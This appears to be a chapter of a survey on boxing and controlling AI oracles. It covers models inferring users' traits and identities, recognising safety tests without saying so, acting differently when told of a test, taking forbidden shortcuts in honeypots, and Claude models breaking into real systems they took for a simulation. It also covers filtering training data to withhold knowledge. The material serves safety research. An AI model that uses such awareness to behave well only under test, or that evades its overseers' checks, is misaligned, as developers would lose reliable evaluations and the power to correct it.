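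Models can also describe habits they learned in training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models that had learned to take risks or write insecure code could describe these habits without being trained to do so. An oracle trained to avoid a subject may therefore notice that it does. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models often make up claims about their mental states, since their training text is full of people describing theirs.

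Lindsey, the paper's author, tried to get around the problem by adding a known pattern to a model's internal activity, such as one associated with writing in capital letters, and comparing the model's report with that pattern. This is clearly better than accepting the model's report unchecked. But it puts the model in a situation unlike any in training or normal use, so even a complete success would reveal little about what models ordinarily detect.

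*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems right. None of these experiments tested whether a model can detect its chips, its building or the people outside. For now, a model that states a correct fact about its hardware has most likely read it, looked it up or guessed.

### What a few comments reveal about their author

The evidence that language models can learn about their operators is much stronger. In 2012 Armstrong argued that we can't know how much a superintelligence could extract from a question. A decade later, researchers could measure how much an ordinary commercial model extracts from casual writing.

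Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could infer about each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They kept the 1,066 inferences they were at least fairly certain of and asked nine language models to infer the same details.

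GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the labels, and one of its first three was right for 95.2 percent. It did best on sex, at 97.8 percent, and worst on income, at 62.5 percent. It named the right location 86.2 percent of the time, without a list to choose from. The models saw only the comments, while the researchers could also see which Reddit forum each comment came from and search the web for the harder cases. Accuracy rose from 51 percent for the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights to 66 percent for the version with 70 billion.

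"Beyond Memorization" (2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. Many people could make this inference, but only if they already knew Melbourne's traffic rules. An oracle that had never read anything about human cities would have learned from the same sentence only that the writer travels and dislikes waiting. The example therefore supports two claims that early authors on AI boxing tended to treat as opposed: a capable reader can learn far more from a message than the writer meant to disclose, and doing so depends heavily on background knowledge, which language models have.

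Human readers inferred the labels, so GPT-4's 85.5 percent accuracy measures how often it agreed with them. The readers were careful but may have been wrong about some of the writers. Staab and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the comments, and found almost none beyond common links and quotations.

Operators might respond by first removing identifying details from their questions. Staab and colleagues tested this approach with a commercial tool that replaced places, names, organisations, dates, ages and other numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86 percent to about 55 percent. Across all the traits the tool was supposed to protect, it helped less when the inference was harder for people. Accuracy fell from 85.0 to 43.9 percent on the easiest cases, but only from 69.2 to 61.5 percent on the hardest. The tool removed what writers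 had stated outright but left much of what a reader had to infer, which an operator is also least likely to notice.

Staab and colleagues also built a chatbot that steered a friendly conversation towards its user's age, sex and location. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users, taking on 20 characters with instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations the chatbot guessed right 59.2 percent of the time. Simulated users may reveal such facts more or less easily than people do. But an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" cannot hold such a conversation, which is a point in favour of the 2012 restriction.

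### From traits to names

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified people by name. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their real names. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed anything that directly identified the person. A second model with a search tool then tried to identify the user from the summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 percent) and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess in nearly all the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

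Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link to information about their careers make little effort to stay anonymous. In a harder test, the agent tried to identify scientists from interviews about their work, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. From 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed past research, it named nine people correctly, as far as the researchers could establish, and two incorrectly.

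When Lermen and colleagues replaced the open web with a fixed set of candidates, their system could still match 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right career profile while keeping 99 percent of its matches correct. An older statistical method matched 0.1 percent. Both methods relied on being given the candidates, whereas a boxed oracle without web access would have only the people it remembers from training. Cutting it off from the web would therefore protect most operators' names quite well, but would be less effective for operators who are famous or have published a lot.

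Names may not matter very much, though. Knowing roughly how old a stranger is, what they do for a living and what annoys them helps in persuading them, and a model can infer these without looking anything up. Operators could have another program rewrite every question in a neutral style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that guesses authors from their style and content, then suggests how to rewrite the text so that the guess fails. Such rewriting may disguise who wrote a question about two drug compounds, but the model would still see the information in the question.

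### Recognising a test

The 2012 oracle paper noted that an oracle might be able to distinguish test questions from real ones. This ability is now called evaluation awareness. Researchers have studied it more closely than any other kind of situational awareness because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether language models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team gathered 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were which. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1. The best result was 0.83 overall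 and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, where a model uses tools to carry out a task. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, the team found that signs of a test included the vocabulary of testing, a tool for submitting answers, and unusually formal exchanges. The models' judgements also correlated strongly with people's, so much of the models' ability is probably ordinary reading comprehension.

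Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They put up to five questions to a model about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or whether the person asking seemed to know the answer already. If vₖ is 1 when the model's answer to question k points to a test and 0 when it does not, and there are K questions, the transcript's score is

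P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K.

Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

In the same study, the choice of questions alone could change a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between some of the models. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the origin of certain programming and office tasks, it judged that they came from a benchmark, but when asked about the motive behind the same tasks, it almost always answered that someone wanted practical work done. Both answers are defensible, since the benchmarks' builders tried to imitate real work, but it is hard to say which represents what the model "believes".

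Every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those with other assistants. A careless researcher could mistake this preference for an ability to recognise tests. Li and colleagues also had to draw their real conversations from public collections, which may not resemble what a company's customers type. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

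The researchers regard their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the model directly. That is reasonable unless the model has a motive to hide what it notices, in which case the scores could be too low to serve as an upper limit.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that a model may recognise a public benchmark because it has memorised the questions, which doesn't require any understanding of its own situation. The review also cites a study by Phuong and colleagues in which models failed tests of situational awareness in a restricted setting, and overall it judges situational awareness "weakly implausible" in current systems. The doubt about memory is well founded, but operators are in the same position whether a model recognises their test through reasoning or from memory. Memory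 may even be the bigger problem, because developers publish their methods. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* cites an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which a model passed a test after training on a description of it but no examples.

A model with an AUROC of 0.89 is still far from recognising every test. It might, for example, spot 80 percent of tests while wrongly suspecting 20 percent of real conversations. If it misbehaved whenever it saw no sign of a test, it would do so in 200 of every 1,000 tests, and its developers would surely catch it. To avoid this, it would have to misbehave only when it was very sure it was not being tested, which would give it fewer opportunities. Partial recognition therefore makes tests less informative but not worthless. The danger is greatest for rare and drastic behaviour, since a model can wait until it is sure.

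### Recognition that the model does not mention

Developers first noticed evaluation awareness because models mentioned being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs with such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent over the course of training. These remarks are easy to count, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

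Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unspoken recognition in six open models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. From an earlier study by Hua and colleagues they took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they introduced the other party as a real user or as an AI evaluator. For each pair, they recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the end of each prompt. If aᵢ is the activity for the real user in pair i and bᵢ is the activity for the evaluator, the average difference

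v = (1/16) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

gives a direction that runs from "test" towards "real use". They could then score any new prompt by how far its activity lies along v.

In every model, this score separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best-performing layer. Yet a judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies, and the prompts with the most test-like activity were not noticeably more likely to produce remarks about tests. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the "test" end, it mentioned tests more often.

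The real conversations in this study came from a collection of user chats, and the test questions came from standard benchmarks. The two sets differ in tone and subject as well as purpose, so the measured direction may partly reflect tone and subject. The two Olmo models, whose makers publish versions from several stages of training, already separated the two kinds of prompt after pretraining, before they were trained to behave as assistants. Later training strengthened the separation. A developer who wanted a model that couldn't tell tests from real use would therefore have to begin with the pretraining text.

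Alternatively, the developer could leave the evidence in place and suppress the recognition itself. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers altered a model's internal activity along directions like v and changed how safely it behaved. None of the early authors described this kind of restriction in detail, though a plan from the 2014 reading group, in which a monitor interrupts forbidden thoughts, came close. The tools are still crude. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing towards "real use" did not reliably reduce the few remarks the models made, and strong pushes caused one model to return nothing.

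### The newest system cards

System cards from 2026, the reports that developers publish with new models, generally describe models' awareness of being tested as common and often unspoken. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's admission that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so, although it mentioned tests less than its predecessor had. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed this awareness at significant rates and that it was "not always verbalized", and found that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

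Other companies report similar findings. According to thezvi, Google's documents show a large increase in evaluation awareness for Gemini 4 Argon, with mixed evidence on whether it affected the results. Thezvi's later post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Constantin (2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

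The most specific recent figures on whether models act on recognizing a test come from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines this card. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's recognition of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

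These percentages describe artificial audits, so they don't indicate how often the model suspects a test when a customer is using it. cheema's main complaint is that the card leaves out how the model's choices changed. The 43 percent could reflect a model that became more careful during tests, which would make it look safer than it is, or one that took risks because it thought nothing was real, which would make it look more dangerous.

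An informal experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a honey-pot task with a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it.

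On most of peralice's other honey-pots, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated, but it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. One would expect this pattern from a model that has become good at spotting traps and only somewhat more honest. However, the findings come from a couple of days' work by one person, who warned that they were tentative and later withdrew a stronger title. Being told about a test also differs from recognising one unaided.

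Developers have responded in part by monitoring real use as well as running tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports, at second hand, that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them. A model can't evade this monitoring by recognising a test, because there is no separate test. However, the first serious misbehaviour the developer sees may happen in real use.

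### When the model guesses wrong

The early proposals treated an oracle's false beliefs, such as belief in a fictional questioner, as protection. False beliefs can also do harm, because a model that mistakes the real world for a simulation may act less carefully.

In 2026, three Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access got into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). For most of the time, they thought those systems were part of the exercise. One model suspected that it had reached the real internet but decided it had not, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

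A language model is prone to this mistake because its training text ends some time before anyone uses it. Unless somebody tells it the date, the present looks like a future it has no record of, and ordinary facts about the present can look like errors in a made-up setting. The builders of simulated worlds worried about flaws that would expose a fake, but out-of-date knowledge can make the real world appear to have similar flaws.

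How sure a model should be before it acts on such a belief depends on what it stands to damage. Suppose that completing a task is worth 1 to it, that damaging a real system costs it 1,000, and that it believes with probability s that the system in front of it is simulated. Breaking in is then worth

1 − 1,000 × (1 − s),

which is positive only if s is above 99.9 percent. A model that cared this much about real damage would leave the system alone unless it were almost certain, and a few odd details would not be enough. If real damage cost it only 2, it would go ahead as soon as it thought a simulation slightly more likely than not.

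Anthropic's published guidance for Claude, which cheema quotes, takes a similar position. It permits the model to say that it suspects a test but advises it to "behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that did this consistently would be safe to test even if it recognised every test, because recognising a test would not change its behaviour. It would also be safe if it was wrong about whether it was being tested. Its operators would no longer need to hide from it whether they were testing it, but they would need to have trained it successfully, which is what the tests were supposed to check.

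Bostrom's anthropic capture, in which an AI tries to please possible simulators, looks less reassuring when the AI believes it is in a hacking exercise. The people who set up the exercise have asked for a break-in, so an AI that wants to please them has a reason to attack whatever it finds.

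## 2022 to 2026: keeping chosen knowledge out of the training data

Developers who want a language model to be ignorant of people, computers or tests have to change the text it learns from. They can train it on an invented world instead of ours, or on our writing with some subjects removed. Jacob Cannell, who in 2010 had wanted to raise AIs in a near copy of the Earth, argued in 2022 for an invented world. Most experiments since then have removed subjects from existing writing.

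### Growing up with magic instead of technology

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell proposed raising AI agents in a "simbox" (short for simulation sandbox), usually a fantasy world where magic replaces technology. The agents would believe they were ordinary people and would have no words for "computation" or "simulation". In his 2010 plan, the inhabitants did research that people outside could use, so their world needed computers. Now he mainly wanted to learn which artificial mind designs produce intelligent and unselfish agents. Developers would then train the winning design on real-world data. Ideally, he thought, this would add only one training run to the many that developers already do while looking for a good design.

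In a typical test, an agent grows up, acquires great powers and then must choose between bringing all the other agents back to life by giving up its own life and ruling the world permanently without them. Human judges score what it does, but the agents never see the scores. This avoids a difficulty in Chalmers's plan, where every reward would have given the inhabitants some information about what people want. The scores still influence which designs survive, but choosing the best of 1,000 designs passes at most 10 bits of information about the judges into the next world.

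Cannell expected ignorance to keep the agents weak as well as unaware. As in 2010, he held that even a genius depends on the surrounding culture, and wrote that a real agent's capability is "completely constrained by its training data". In a footnote he conceded part of the argument of "That Alien Message", that a superintelligence with vast computing power could perhaps infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime. He thought this would take about as much computation as a whole civilisation, and that the operators would notice.

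Religion worried Cannell more. Agents who believe that a god will judge them after death have a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges can't tell whether they are unselfish. This is another form of evaluation awareness, and the believers would be right that someone was judging them. He therefore wanted writers to invent cultures without divine judgement, or with gods who reward something irrelevant. He admitted that human societies have repeatedly come to believe in judgement after death, but took some encouragement from Confucianism and the Greek philosophers.

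A reviewer in *Blog post review* (2022) found Cannell's post potentially important but long-winded, with the most relevant ideas near the end. Readers also worried that making a world realistic enough to test an agent's values would conflict with keeping it different enough from ours to prevent escape, and they doubted that simboxes would get enough computing power.

Cannell suggested starting with the least expensive version, a text adventure in which agents type commands and a language model describes what happens. Because that model was trained on text about computers and simulations, any of its descriptions might introduce a modern idea. He also kept the human-controlled characters from his 2010 plan, who might leak such ideas too.

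Cannell himself argues that minds with similar designs differ mainly because they grow up with different data, so a good result in the test may not carry over to the real world. If an agent gives up its life in a world of magic, that shows how its design turns out when trained on that world's data. The same design trained on the internet would be a different mind, and developers would be relying on it to be just as generous. The test still seems worth running, because a design that produces selfish agents even in a simple world is a poor candidate for ours.

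### Filtering out one subject

Data filtering starts from ordinary text and removes chosen subjects before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports the most thorough public test of this method. The paper studies open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can usually undo this with a little more training. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material.

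For safety, the researchers used fairly harmless biological facts as a substitute for dangerous ones. Experts had chosen these facts because people who know them are more likely to know dangerous ones. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents about the subject, and a program then searched every document in the training data for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the pretraining documents. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, could then judge whether each remaining document was really about the subject or just mentioned it. The whole process took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

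The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms from the word list, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. Another version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96 percent there, keeping nearly half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

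It was hard to test whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25. The researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also gave a version that showed the model one choice at a time and compared the probabilities it assigned. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above some models treated after training with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

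Filtering had no noticeable effect on tests of other academic subjects, everyday reasoning or reading comprehension. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of harmless biology because these fields overlap too much with the filtered subject. Someone who wanted a model to compare two drug compounds might care about those fields.

The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject far better than models with earlier safeguards when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens about it, over 10,000 steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to keep knowledge out of an oracle, because routine updates could otherwise bring back what its operators thought they had removed.

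### Supplying the missing facts

Filtering offers little protection once someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still use information about the subject that they hadn't learned in training. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the abstract.

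This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could leave a dangerous subject out of a model's training data, keep the facts in a database, and connect the database only for trusted users. The database would work like the knowledge module of the 2012 oracle paper but cover only one subject. Operators of a boxed oracle could do the same, although a detailed question about the subject would partly undo the filter.

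O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors, which were subtle enough to get past a non-expert in one version and glaring in the other, and added the results to the final stage of training. This worked no better than leaving the documents out, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological ideas in general, which helped them guess. The result is a reason to doubt Cannell's 2010 plan to falsify the scientific evidence in a simulated world, though his falsehoods would have had to be consistent with each other, and the errors in these documents probably weren't.

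Other groups had removed toxic text from training data, and some of their models became easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can learn from almost any text. If they are right, filtering is much better at keeping a model from learning a laboratory technique than from learning what flatters or frightens people.

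These results all come from models of one size, and the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the standard test. They acknowledge that better attacks might recover more of the filtered knowledge.

### Inferring a city from distances

Even a perfect filter removes only what documents say outright. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models could infer a fact from thousands of clues, none of which stated it.

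The researchers took five large cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and replaced each name with a number, so that Paris became "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on a set of examples) to predict the distance and compass direction between these cities and others. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer. The researchers also made the distances slightly inaccurate so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

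One training example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as about 16,900 kilometres. That fits Paris, but it also fits Halifax in Canada and Conakry in Guinea, because all the places at a given distance from Sydney lie on a circle. A clue about Mumbai would rule out Halifax and Conakry, since Paris is about 7,000 kilometres from Mumbai, whereas Conakry is over 9,000 and Halifax over 11,000. This second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance decides between them. Anyone with a map and the clues could do this, but GPT-3.5 was trained on the clues one at a time and had none of them in its prompt when it answered questions.

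When asked which city the number stood for, the model named the right one 56 percent of the time on average. It also did fairly well on questions that needed a further step, such as which food is common there. Its predictions of distances to faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average, about the distance from Paris to Brussels. It probably identified Paris partly because Paris is by far the best-known city in roughly the right place, and an obscure town would have been harder to identify.

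Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability in other tasks, though it was less reliable in some. Models trained on separate coin flips gave a higher probability to a bias of 0.8 when that was the coin's true bias than when the true bias was 0.7. The difference was clear enough to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly, although their direct answers were often wrong. Telling the two biases apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples. Models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write down simple functions such as x + 14 but struggled with more complicated ones. When the examples came from two functions at once and no name linked them, the models did poorly, though better than chance.

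GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On the city task, GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 clues in the prompt and did not let it reason in writing. So training can teach a model something it can't work out from the same kind of evidence in a conversation. The inference also leaves no written trace, so operators who read everything the model writes could still miss it.

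The experiment made inference easy by providing 5,045 examples for each city, all about distance and direction and all using the same label for it. In filtered text, the clues to a withheld fact would be scattered among billions of irrelevant words, with nothing to connect them. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety. Much stronger models have since replaced both of the ones they fine-tuned, so their judgment is now much less reassuring.

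"Deep Ignorance" provides some indirect evidence. Its filtered models were trained on plenty of text about neighbouring subjects, yet scored at chance on the harder version of the test, so they evidently did not reconstruct the missing facts. But the models were small, and many of those facts were the results of particular experiments, which even an excellent reasoner can't always deduce from a textbook. Facts about operators may be easier to infer. A developer might delete its laboratory's address from its records but train a model on years of the laboratory's deliveries, holidays and weather. Those records would refer to the laboratory by one label and contain thousands of small clues to its location, much like the data about City 50337.

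### Removing text about AI

A developer might also want to limit what a model learns about AI. Training text contains many stories about machines that deceive or kill their makers, as well as research papers that explain how an AI might do so. A model trained on such text may learn to predict that AIs behave this way, and then behave this way itself when told that it is an AI.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. A word list picked out general discussion of AI and hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, about the same share as the biology filter. The model trained on the filtered data kept a basic knowledge of what AI is.

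The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers or to the model's own values. Filtering reduced how often the model chose the bad action from 45 to 31 percent on the main set of questions, and from 40 to 22 percent on a second set. A model choosing at random would do so 50 percent of the time, so even the unfiltered model was not strongly inclined to choose the bad action.

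Adding text worked much better than removing it. When Tice and colleagues left the original text alone and mixed in about 1 percent of invented documents in which AIs behave well, the bad choices fell to 9 percent. Many of these documents described situations like those in the main questions, so the model had in a sense seen the answers. But it also made bad choices on only 6 percent of the second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents. Filtering and adding good examples together did about as well as adding the examples alone. The advantage remained after the models were trained as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model given good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on unfiltered text without them.

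Tice and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to include good examples than to try to remove every bad one. This is the opposite of Chalmers's advice to let in as little information as possible. However, they were trying to influence what a model does, whereas he also wanted to limit what it could plan. Their questions don't measure whether a model can recognise a test or work out who is running it. The invented documents might help it do so, because they describe AIs in high-stakes situations that resemble safety tests.

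After assistant training, a model whose pretraining included extra stories about badly behaved AIs unexpectedly made bad choices less often than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that later training can correct a fault more easily if the model has already learned it clearly. A developer who filtered out every description of deception might therefore make deception harder to train away. But this is one result from one experiment, and in some of their other tests the bad examples had a lasting bad effect.

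### Models that stop at a date

Training a model only on text written before a certain year excludes every trace of computers built later, which no word list could reliably do. Researchers have trained many models this way, mostly for economics and history. Testing a forecasting method on past events, for example, requires a model that wasn't trained on text about what happened next. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) gives the example of a model that, when applied to an earlier period, associates the energy company Enron with bankruptcy before it failed or recognizes the term "COVID-19" before it was coined.

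*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several English model families. TiMaGPT has twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has one for each year from 1999 to 2024. The training data for both families includes text about computers. Ranke-4B has much earlier cutoffs, from 1913 to 1946, the year newspapers introduced the public to the electronic computer ENIAC.

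*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the making of TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-weight model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from digitised library books. The model should have no information about the First World War, antibiotics, electronic computers or the companies that make AI. Its training text may well have included the idea of a thinking machine, though. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* describes a people who destroyed their machines for fear that they would evolve minds.

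Later facts were hard to keep out because modern people had handled the books. Libraries had added stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' names, and digitising had left web addresses in the text. Luo and colleagues used fixed rules to remove what they could find, but say that removing all of it remains hard. They report that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still writes "Digitized by Google". Chalmers had feared that builders would leave quirks like this in a simulated world. A reader who found the same strange phrase in thousands of unrelated Victorian books could infer that one later organisation had processed them all.

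Another model, Talkie-1930, gives the correct answer when asked who was US president in 1936, although its training text is supposed to end in 1930. Luo and colleagues treat this as a leak, and they are probably right. But Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a well-informed person could have made a lucky guess. Any test of whether a model lacks certain knowledge has this problem, since a correct answer may come from a leak or from a good inference.

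To look for leaks more systematically, Luo and colleagues gave models short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the surprise of each one. Surprise is the model's pretraining loss on the description, in bits, divided by the description's length in bytes, so a 40-byte description to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 2^60 scores 1.5. For models trained on old text, surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while for Llama 3.1, a modern model, it was about the same for every period. This shows that the cutoffs work on the whole, but it can't rule out leaks, because a few stray facts would hardly change an average.

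Later facts can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions, since modern people or modern AIs usually write the examples. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". A modern AI wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then checked, and a modern AI also chose which subsequent examples to keep. Bostrom's remark about the file on peptides applies here, because a selection can reveal something about whoever made it.

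Other teams use a modern AI to screen examples for later information, and how well this works depends largely on the instructions they give it. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the AI had to reject anything unavailable before 2000, as well as older subjects that became important only later. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a looser rule, which rejects facts that could go out of date. Its instructions classify "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as timeless because a historical fact about software won't change. But React 18 came out in 2022, so the statement would leak later information into any model with an earlier cutoff.

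### How capable the old-text models are

Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with other models on two sets of school science questions (ARC) and on HellaSwag, where a model chooses how an everyday situation continues. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on each.

| Model | Text ends | Weights | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
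| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM did somewhat worse overall than the largest GPT-2, which has about a fifth as many weights, and far worse than a small modern model. Some of the gap comes from test questions about later science and modern household objects, which text from before 1913 couldn't cover. Luo and colleagues also had much less text, much of it with scanning errors, and trained on it about two and a half times over. Talkie-1930 trained on 260 billion tokens and is nearly twice the size, so its better scores don't show how much 17 more years of knowledge help. The supply of text from before 1913 is fixed, which limits how far better training can close the gap.

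These models are the closest thing so far to an AI trained without information about computers, but they would not have reassured Chalmers. Although TypewriterLM's training text can't teach it what a data centre is, the text includes novels, parliamentary debates and trials at London's Old Bailey. These contain many examples of people lying, pleading and persuading one another, including prisoners winning over their judges.

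### The price of withholding more

Withholding one technical subject, or most talk of AI, is cheap because a limited number of documents discuss it and they use distinctive words.

Removing all references to computers would discard much more text, including much of the web and most recent science. People refer to computers constantly while discussing something else, such as when they tell a reader to click a link, apologise for a late email or describe how they analysed some data. Training only on old text avoids the filtering, but it provides about a tenth as many distinct tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used and omits more than a century of discoveries. A model trained on text up to 1913 would have learned about aspirin but not penicillin, so it could hardly help anyone choose between two modern drug compounds. Its operators could explain the chemistry in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues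 did with their abstracts, but they would then have to supply much of what they had withheld.

Removing information about people from the training data is harder still, because neither a cutoff date nor a word list can separate it from the rest. Even a dry report of a drug trial records what patients complained of, how many stopped taking the pills, and what their doctors hoped to find.
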